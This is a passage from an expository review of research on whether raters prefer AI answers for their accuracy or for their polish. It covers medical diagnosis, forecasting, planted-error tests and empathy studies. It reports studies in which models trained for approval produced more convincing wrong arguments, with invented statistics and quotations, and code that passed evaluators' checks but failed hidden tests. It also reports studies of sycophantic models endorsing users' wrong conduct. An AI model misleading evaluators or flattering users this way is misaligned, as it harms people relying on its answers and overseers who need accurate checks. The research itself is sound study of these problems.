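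Physicians had fewer resources in an earlier version of the test. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 generalists, working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, solved 19.9% of the journal's cases. The physicians tested in 2026 scored higher, which suggests that access to references helps, although the groups may have differed in other ways. The 2026 group still scored 47 points below the AI.

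A larger limitation is that the comparison included neither specialists nor medical teams, who usually handle cases this hard, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The same report says GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the journal's cases with only a short prompt. Most of the lead therefore came from a general-purpose model, not from Microsoft's coordination of several agents.

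Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them (18%). If the other records had a similar error rate, the test graded some answers incorrectly. But both sides were graded against the same diagnoses, so these errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. The exchanges were also simulated in writing, and the software playing the patient could make up a finding if the record didn't contain one.

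### Forecasts that events decide

Forecasts can be scored without experts. Forecasters give the probability of a future event, and the score depends only on that probability and whether the event happens. One common score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores −0.22 and one who gave it 60% scores −0.51. If it doesn't happen, they score −1.61 and −0.92. Confidence improves the score only when the forecaster is right, whereas a confident tone may win a rater's approval even when the answer is wrong.

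In a comparison run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The bots may therefore be slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals, but they are very unlikely to be 20 points behind, as they were in the second quarter of 2025.

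This parity applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Other results from 2026 are similar or better for AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AIs had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, on a separate test.

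### Why winning these tests does not explain preferences elsewhere

Style cannot explain the results in diagnosis and forecasting, which show that AI can match or beat skilled people at difficult judgments. These results make the judgment view more plausible in general, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI wins blinded comparisons only because it writes well.

But an AI's skill at one task doesn't reliably predict its skill at another. GPT-3.5 won the Reddit comparison but lost to human programmers and to the German drug information service. Even within medicine, diagnosing a condition is a different task from telling the patient what to do about it. MAI-DxO's score did not measure the safety of treatment, and NOHARM found severe omissions in the advice of models that do very well on tests of medical knowledge.

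Nobody chose between written answers in the diagnostic or forecasting tests, so those tests don't explain why the law professors voted for the AI's answers. The professors may have voted for the prose, even if the AI also had better judgment.

Forecasting could let researchers measure both which answers readers trust and which are more accurate, because AI forecasters can explain their reasoning in writing. Hindustan Times calls this useful for persuading decision-makers. Researchers could give blinded readers pairs of written forecasts, one by a bot and one by a professional, and ask which they trust more before the outcome is known. They could then score both forecasts against the outcome. The most informative pairs would be those in which the professional scored better, since they would show whether readers had still trusted the bot.

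## Whether raters notice when an appealing answer is wrong

An ordinary sample may contain very few pairs in which the more appealing answer is wrong, so researchers can construct them.

Researchers start with cases that have known answers, such as a contracts question that a statute settles or a patient whose diagnosis a later test confirmed. For each case, they write a right answer, then make a copy with one planted error, either a false statement or an omission, such as leaving out the advice to go to a hospital. Experts confirm that the original is right and the altered copy is wrong.

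As in a rewriting experiment, the researchers then write a plain and a polished version of both answers. They need all four versions because if every polished answer were wrong, raters might notice and score well just by rejecting polished answers.

The instructions also affect whether raters notice errors. Raters who know that some answers contain mistakes will look for them, but raters in most blinded comparisons only have to say which answer is better. A test meant to explain the results of those comparisons should give raters the same question and the same amount of time.

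### Readiness to approve and ability to discriminate

Suppose raters judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and at first they approve 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. An editor then polishes every answer without changing its content, and new raters approve 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | Correct verdicts | d′ |
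|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 1.03 |
| After polishing | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 0.80 |

The content is the same, and raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a company that tracked only approval would see a rise of 12.5 points and might think its answers had improved.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. In this model, each answer gives the rater an impression of how sound it is, and the rater approves if the impression is above some threshold. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

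d′ = *z*(share of right answers approved) − *z*(share of wrong answers approved)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 1.28. d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 before polishing and 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 after. A d′ of zero means that raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, whatever their overall approval rate.

Raters in the example became more willing to approve answers, but that explains only part of the rise in approval of wrong answers. If d′ had stayed at 1.03 while approval of right answers rose to 95%, approval of wrong answers would have risen to about 73%. It rose to 80%, and the remaining seven points come from raters becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

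The same model predicts what raters would do if they had to choose between two answers. Suppose the threshold stays the same and polish makes answers seem sounder. Raters would then choose the right answer this often:

| | Against a plain wrong answer | Against a polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain right answer | 77% | 62% |
| Polished right answer | 84% | 71% |

Raters do somewhat better than guessing even on the least favorable kind of pair. An ordinary blinded comparison mixes these kinds of pairs in unknown proportions, along with pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong.

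Researchers need a lot of data to detect a change in d′. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers rated at each stage, a drop from 1.03 to 0.80 could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 840 of each for the drop to be statistically significant, and more if the same people or answers contributed many of the ratings.

A test that uses only wrong answers can't measure how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. *CLExEval* (2026), which tests AI judges of clinical reasoning, includes 142 outputs that human experts had scored very low. The researchers gave four AI judges the case and the correct diagnosis and counted how many of these outputs each judge passed. This test can identify a judge that is too lenient, but a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score, so researchers also need to know how often each judge passes good outputs.

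### Lay readers and inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used a version of this design, sorting existing answers by accuracy instead of planting errors. They took 150 questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). The researchers combined these verdicts and classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

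They selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 by doctors, then recruited 300 lay participants, 100 for each of three experiments. In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer and were right only 50% to 53% of the time, so they could not reliably tell the source. In the second, 96 participants each rated ten unlabeled answers, imagining they were the patient.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
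|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on the first three measures. The low-accuracy answers scored about as well as the doctors' or slightly better. There were no significant differences in how inclined participants were to follow the advice.

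Length doesn't explain these ratings, because answers averaged 40 to 47 words in all three groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in emotional tone or on a readability formula. But participants said the AI answers were easier to understand, and several of the doctors' answers that Shekar and colleagues printed are cramped and contain typing errors. The AI may therefore have benefited from polish that the formula did not detect.

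The main finding, that people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, doesn't directly test whether they notice errors, because the researchers did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy. Doctors also usually post on such forums voluntarily and may not be giving their best answers, as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out. Comparing the two groups of AI answers is more relevant. Participants may have noticed some of the problems, but they still judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones (a d′ of about 0.5).

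That comparison has a confounder. GPT-3 answered each question only once, so the high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers were about different questions, and the questions it got wrong may also have been harder for lay readers to judge.

An answer labeled "low accuracy" wasn't necessarily wrong. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybe" verdicts went into the low-accuracy group even though no physician had called it inaccurate. The four physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. When three of the original four rated both kinds of answers knowing the source, they scored the AI answers much lower. Distrust of AI may therefore have put some sound answers in the low-accuracy group, and lay participants would have been right to accept those.

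GPT-3 is older than ChatGPT, so the 44% figure doesn't measure how often current models are wrong, but the design is still useful. Researchers repeating it today would probably need harder questions to collect 30 wrong answers, and they should have blinded experts check the doctors' answers as well. They could also get both a right and a wrong AI answer to each question, so that question difficulty doesn't affect the comparison.

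### Physicians checking AI drafts

Lay readers can miss a medical error simply because they don't know enough medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested people who do. In their simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

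- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. The average physician missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

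In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. They were judging the whole set, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant errors, so a favorable view was understandable. But a health system that relied on the survey to decide whether the tool was safe would not have learned that most of its physicians had let through a draft that described a child's emergency as a stomach bug.

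The experiment is good evidence that experts can miss serious errors in routine work. It is weaker evidence that the AI's style made them miss the errors, because it did not include plainer drafts, or drafts by colleagues, with the same errors. Physicians may skim any reply that looks finished. The task also differed from a blinded comparison, in which a second answer can expose an omission in the first.

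The miss rate alone doesn't show whether physicians noticed the errors, because someone who rewrote every reply from scratch would probably fix most of them without noticing. To calculate d′, researchers would also need to count how often physicians rejected or substantially changed drafts that were already correct.

Readers may miss errors partly because they judge answers by surface features. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which can hide factual mistakes. They also found the work overwhelming, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the results. Tired people are likely to rely on whatever is easiest to see, and counting citations takes much less effort than looking them up. The hospital physicians who were no less satisfied with reports full of invented sources may also have relied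 on the number of citations instead of checking them.

### Answers trained to win approval

Wen and colleagues trained small AI models to win approval, rather than writing wrong answers themselves, and tested whether the training made the models' mistakes harder for people to spot. Both tasks had known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

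For the reading task, the researchers trained the models with two kinds of reward. One came from a model that imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

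The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training hardly improved the models' correctness, but it had a large effect on the evaluators:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
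|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

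Greater leniency doesn't explain the first row. Lenient evaluators would also approve more of the right answers, which would offset much of the increase in errors. If about half of the answers were right and evaluators could still tell right from wrong as well as before, approving 65% of the wrong answers would have produced an error rate of about 44%. The actual rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

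#### How the answers misled people

In the reading task, the untrained model's wrong answers were often easy to spot, for example because it started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

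The programs, however, became harder to read. Evaluators who could no longer follow the logic relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A clearer program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators approved more wrong programs because the mistakes were harder to find, even though the code had become less attractive.

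The evaluators did not put less effort into judging the trained model's work. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on it, an average of 558 seconds against 540. Those judging the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, but the average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read that much, so the evaluators had to rely largely on the model's account of a text they hadn't finished. The results are therefore more relevant to hurried checking than to the judgment of an expert who knows the material.

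#### A failed retest

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the program cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. According to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could reward a correct answer only by luck. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

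They then switched to a newer model that could take in the full passage, showed the passage to the reward model as well, and had the newer model reason step by step. Training on Chatbot Arena preferences then raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened its passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

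*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* also reports the original researchers' reply that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is true of many raters, but it is less persuasive as a description of how a developer would train a model, since few would deliberately hide the text that the model has to answer questions about.

The retest covered only one of the three setups and did not include human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and nobody in this exchange has shown what happens when the descriptions are complete. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they object that these experiments don't show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

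This criticism matters much less for the findings about the evaluators, because they approved more wrong answers after training, whatever caused the model to write them. The faults may even have made the reading task a better test of appeal. A reward model without access to the passage can only reward how convincing an argument sounds, so the training changed how persuasive the answers were but barely changed their correctness. A researcher deliberately polishing wrong answers would aim for much the same effect.

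Another result from Wen and colleagues fits this reading. When they rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, the models' explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, so training for correct answers does not automatically produce persuasive arguments.

These models had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A current model would get far more of the reading questions right, but its few mistakes might be harder to notice. Researchers could test this by showing raters its wrong answers alongside right ones.

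### How far constructed cases apply to ordinary use

The main objection to these designs is that they contain too many wrong answers. Half of the answers in a constructed test may be wrong, and the researchers may have chosen or written the wrong ones to convince raters. If only one in 20 answers is wrong in ordinary use, a rater who is fooled by polished errors will seldom see one.

The usual reply is that the test measures the rater's sensitivity to errors, which researchers can combine with a separate measurement of the model's error rate. Here are the raters from the invented example, first in a test where half the answers are wrong, then in use, where 5% are.

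| Share of all answers that are wrong | Share of approved answers that are wrong, before polishing | Share of approved answers that are wrong, after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Quoting the 46% as the risk of relying on approved answers would overstate that risk more than tenfold. But the bottom row isn't entirely reassuring, because a person who accepted every answer would be wrong 5% of the time, and accepting only the polished answers these raters approved lowers that rate by less than a fifth.

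Researchers sometimes make this correction. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages reviewed AI reasoning. The paper warns that its sample deliberately included extra flagged cases, so its rates should not be applied to the full collection. Wen and colleagues began with a sample balanced between correct and incorrect outputs, added cases where training had changed the outcome, and then weighted the evaluators' verdicts to represent the whole set.

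Researchers need a sample of real requests to find out how often answers are wrong in use. In a project described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared drafts by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three other models with real responses. Studies like this can estimate the error rate, while a planted-error test estimates the chance that a physician will catch each error.

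Combining the two figures assumes that raters are equally good at catching errors in both settings, which is doubtful. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues think their physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. In the simulation, 22% of drafts contained a planted error. If only 2% do in practice, physicians may check even less carefully and miss a larger share. The simulation would then overstate how often physicians encounter errors and understate how likely they are to miss them.

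Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a software detector that looks for signs of flawed programs in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar detector scored 0.993 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, where nobody had planted the flaws, the detector did little better than chance. Human readers don't work like this detector, but the result is a good reason to include errors that current models have made by themselves.

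## Whether recipients judge answers as onlookers do

Most of the raters described so far judged answers to somebody else's question. The person who asked knows more about the problem than any onlooker does, and also has more reason to hope for a particular answer. Researchers have used four kinds of rater:

| Rater | Best placed to judge | Likely to misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert onlooker, such as a physician reading a stranger's question | Whether the content is right and what is missing | Whether the person who asked would understand it or feel cared for |
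| Lay onlooker | Whether the wording is clear to a non-specialist | Correctness, and fit with anything the question didn't mention |
| Imagined recipient, who pictures being in the situation | Roughly how the answer would feel to read | How it would feel to somebody who has the problem |
| Actual recipient | Whether the answer fits their situation and helped them feel better | Correctness, especially when the answer flatters them |

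Onlookers are harder to flatter than recipients, because a reassurance like "you did nothing wrong" isn't about them. But they also lose nothing if the advice is bad, so they have less reason to read it closely.

### Patients who rate answers to other patients

For *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from German support groups and clinic visits. GPT-4o and two specialists answered them. Each of 189 patients then read a random set of ten questions with both answers unlabeled. These patients knew the subject from experience, but they were reading replies to other people. They preferred the AI's answers 64.9% of the time and the specialists' 18.5% of the time, and rated the rest equally.

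Another specialist, a coauthor who did not know who had written each answer, judged the same answers, so an expert onlooker can be compared with lay ones. On a scale that combined completeness with satisfaction, the patients gave the AI 4.5 out of 5 and the specialists 3.4. The expert found the two sources about equally accurate and complete, but more often gave the AI's answers to easy and medium questions the top mark for overall quality. The expert corrected 13 of the AI's answers and 9 of the specialists', a difference that could be due to chance. One of the AI's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information.

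The patients may have been rewarding length, since the AI's answers were more than twice as long. But the expert may have overlooked gaps that matter to a patient. Asked how much to drink after surgery, the specialist gave amounts and said they are hard to reach in the first six months. The AI gave an amount and advised taking small sips and avoiding carbonated drinks. A surgeon who already knows this advice could consider both answers complete, even though a patient new to it would learn more from the AI's.

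In two American surveys, people rated replies to patient messages they had not sent themselves, though DHInsights' *Patients prefer AI-written messages … until they learn "who" wrote them* (2025) calls these raters patients. At Stanford, participants gave AI replies to 59 clinical questions an average satisfaction score of 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for clinicians' replies. The AI's replies were nearly six times as long (1,470 characters against 254), and among the physicians' replies, longer ones scored higher. At Duke, 1,455 people mildly preferred AI-written replies but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved.

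### Imagining the situation

Lay onlookers also tend to prefer AI when the reply is meant to comfort someone. In *HEART* (2026), a test built on stored conversations about emotional problems, blinded raters chose the AI's next message in 46.8% of comparisons and a person's in 35.8%. The people who had sought support in those conversations never saw the new messages. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 onlookers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders.

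Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht later gave the same replies to people who imagined being the recipient (*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 2026). In one of four experiments, 195 students read situations rewritten to address them as "you." Each time, they chose whether to hear from a person or an AI, received a reply from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. They rated the AI's replies 0.18 points higher than the human ones for empathy and 0.21 points higher for making them feel heard.

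That small lead doesn't show that imagined recipients are less impressed by AI than onlookers are. These students knew the source and had chosen it, and the published results don't put the two groups' ratings on a common scale. The size of the lead seems to depend more on who wrote the human replies. In two similar experiments where undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI led by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

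The students also chose to hear from a person 62% of the time, and participants in the other two experiments did so about 57% of the time. High ratings for a source's replies are therefore a poor guide to whether people would choose that source.

### Answers to people's own situations

Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested actual recipients in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a complex situation they faced. The researchers randomly gave each of them a reply written by a person or an AI and labeled it, truthfully or falsely, as human or AI. AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but an AI label made them feel less heard, so an honestly labeled AI reply would lose some of its advantage.

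The experiment is some of the best evidence that AI's advantage does not depend on having onlookers judge the replies. The advantage persisted when people read replies to their own problems. But the AI was compared with strangers, so a reply from a friend who knows the history might still have done better.

Yin and colleagues also had outside raters judge the same replies. These raters found the AI offered more emotional support and held back on practical suggestions, which may help explain why recipients felt heard. But the raters assessed what the replies contained, while the recipients reported how they felt, so the study doesn't measure how far the two groups disagreed.

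In the last experiment by Wenger and colleagues, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or AI reply for each. About eight hours later, they began to receive real, clearly labeled replies to one situation for which they had chosen a person and one for which they had chosen AI. The paper found overall that people preferred to choose human replies but rated the AI replies they received more highly. This comparison has a selection problem, because someone might choose AI for a minor annoyance at work and a person for a bereavement, and a good reply to the first is much easier to write.

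Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, avoided that problem by giving some people the partner they had not chosen. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other, told them which, and let them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listeners were other participants. After exclusions, 944 people who had shared an experience remained.

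Only people who had asked for an AI rated it better than a human listener. The AI's average advantage in a study of recipients can therefore depend on how many of them wanted an AI beforehand. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether they had originally wanted an AI or a person.

Shi and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis that found an AI advantage of 0.55 standard deviations in short empathic replies, which means an AI reply has about a 65% chance of outscoring a human one. Most of the studies they review hid the source of the replies and did not let participants choose it. Outside a laboratory, people usually know when they are talking to a chatbot.

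### Identical words under different labels

Researchers can measure the effect of that knowledge by changing only the label on a reply. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some labeled as human and some as AI. They rated the "human" replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped with a "human" reply also rated it lower.

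The result held across different lengths, delays and AI models. It came mainly from replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings. Before their chats, participants in the studies by Shi and colleagues likewise expected a person to be more supportive than an AI, but more judgmental.

The label has a similar effect on medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable when they thought it came from AI. Ratings fell about as much when the advice was attributed to a person working with AI. The label did not change how easy people found the advice to understand. Trained onlookers can be affected too. The clinical psychology students in the study that Dolan describes preferred the AI's therapy text until they learned that a machine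 had written it.

Whether it is a bias to rate the same answer lower because of its source depends on what the answer is for. A dose of medicine is right or wrong whoever recommends it, so a reader who can check the advice is mistaken to mark it down for its source. A reader who can't check it may reasonably treat the source as a clue. When the answer is meant to comfort, part of the benefit may come from knowing that a person chose to write it. A blinded comparison removes that benefit, so it tests the wording more fairly but predicts less well how much recipients would gain from an answer they know came from a chatbot.

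Labels appear to change what people say about a text more than they change its influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written arguments about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of people who saw an AI label believed it. Their views moved only 1.04 points less than those of people who saw a human label, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more).

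### When recipients prefer the worse answer

Recipients are at a disadvantage in judging answers because they may want to be told they are right, however well they know their own situation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this most thoroughly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They define sycophancy as excessive agreement or flattery, including approval of what a user has done.

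The study includes the test of 11 AI models that Quartz described. One of the test's three datasets contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in every post. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

That figure should be interpreted with care. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models gave only a one-word verdict on these posts, so a model choosing at random would also have cleared about half of the writers. Telling a habit of agreeing from poor moral judgment would also require knowing how often the models cleared people whom the forum had cleared. When answering ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more than human advisers did, which is more convincing evidence of such a habit.

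#### Three experiments on being told you are right

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged each writer in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read either a reply that approved of their conduct or one that sided with the forum. GPT-4o produced the critical reply by rewriting its approving one with a human critic's arguments while keeping the original style.

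In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after approval than after criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
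|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the approving AI more. Many described it as "objective" or "fair," about as often as people who had received criticism described theirs that way, so they don't seem to have noticed that it was taking their side. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

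The first experiment also varied the style of each reply, making it either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. This kind of crossed design could separate substance from style in comparisons of AI and human answers. Warmth had no clear effect on how people rated the reply's quality, whether they thought they themselves were right, or whether they would apologize. Their approval depended on the verdict itself. Matching answers for length and tone would therefore not remove this appeal, because agreement with the recipient is part of an answer's substance.

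The second experiment varied the label. People who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.64 points higher for quality and were more inclined to come back for more advice. But the label had no significant effect on how much the reply changed people's view of the conflict. As with the policy messages, people who thought less of an AI adviser were still influenced by it.

#### How strong the case against recipients is

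In the imagined conflicts, participants gave the higher rating to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. The forum's readers had found the writer at fault even though they had seen only the writer's side of the story. Those readers had no reason to prefer either verdict, whereas the participants were picturing themselves as the accused. Imagining a stake in the answer seems to have been enough to make people worse judges of it.

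The third experiment involved real stakes, but nobody had established who was right in those conflicts. The critical AI criticized everyone, so it must have criticized some people unfairly, and they had good reason to dislike it. The effects on beliefs about being right were about half as large as with imagined conflicts, and the effects on repair were smaller still. People may have firmer views about a conflict they lived through, or the real conflicts may have been more ambiguous. Either way, researchers can't rely on imagined recipients to estimate the size of an effect on real ones.

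None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because in trials people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologize. They also can't show whether people liked being agreed with or disliked being told they had behaved badly. Either way, a company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would keep the one that left people less willing to make amends.

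#### What onlookers notice

Cheng and colleagues did not have onlookers rate the replies, so they did not test whether onlookers would have preferred the critical ones. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lay onlookers would not necessarily object to the agreement. In that study, GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

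Both roles made the replies more soothing, but they had opposite effects on agreement. The "friend" more often accepted the writer's account of what had gone wrong or who was to blame, while the "therapist" more often offered another way of looking at it. A majority of lay raters noticed such agreement in only 60% of the cases where two clinically trained raters both found it, but recognized its absence 86% of the time.

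The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Unlike the recipients in the *Science* study, they did not reward agreement, but they didn't penalize it either. This fits the idea that onlookers are harder to flatter, although the friend and therapist roles differed much less than a model told to approve of everything and one told to condemn everything. The agreement was also not always a fault, since some of the writers had presumably been treated badly, but no one checked which ones had.

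### Whose empathy ratings predict the results of therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have compared recipients' judgments with onlookers' for decades, and they can test both against treatment outcomes. Clients rate how well their therapist understands them, observers rate recordings of the sessions, and therapists rate themselves. *Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (2018), the later of two meta-analyses of these studies by Robert Elliott and colleagues, covered 82 samples and 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy ratings and outcome. This moderate relationship leaves more than 90% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

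In their earlier meta-analysis (2011), clients' and observers' ratings of a therapist's empathy both predicted outcomes better than therapists' ratings of themselves. Clients' ratings did slightly better than observers', but the difference was not statistically significant. The recipient view might lead one to expect a larger difference. Onlookers who hear a session appear to pick up much of what matters about the therapist's empathy.

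The small advantage for clients' ratings may also be partly an artifact. Clients often rate both the therapist and their own progress, so a generally positive attitude would raise both scores. Clients who are getting better may also remember the therapist as more understanding. Observers' ratings avoid the first problem, so their correlation with outcome is more informative than a correlation of the same size for clients' ratings.

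These findings come from human therapists whom clients met repeatedly, and they may not apply to a chatbot's reply. After a few weeks, a client might lose confidence in a therapist who always agreed, or might stop improving and say so. A recipient who rates one reply has no such experience. People can also feel understood without being in the right, so a recipient could judge very well whether a reply was comforting but poorly whether to follow its advice.

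### Measuring the gap directly

The existing studies come close to comparing recipients with onlookers, but none cleanly measures the difference between their judgments. In the surgery study, both groups were onlookers. Yin and colleagues asked their two groups different questions. One paper showed the crisis responders' replies to onlookers and another showed them to people who imagined being the recipients, but the two papers had different rules about labels and choice.

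In a direct test, recipients would describe a real problem and rate two unlabeled replies, one by AI and one by a person. Lay onlookers would read the same description and replies and answer the same questions. The gap between the groups is the AI's lead among recipients minus its lead among onlookers. If recipients rated the AI's reply 0.3 points higher than the person's and onlookers rated it 0.8 points higher, the gap would be −0.5.

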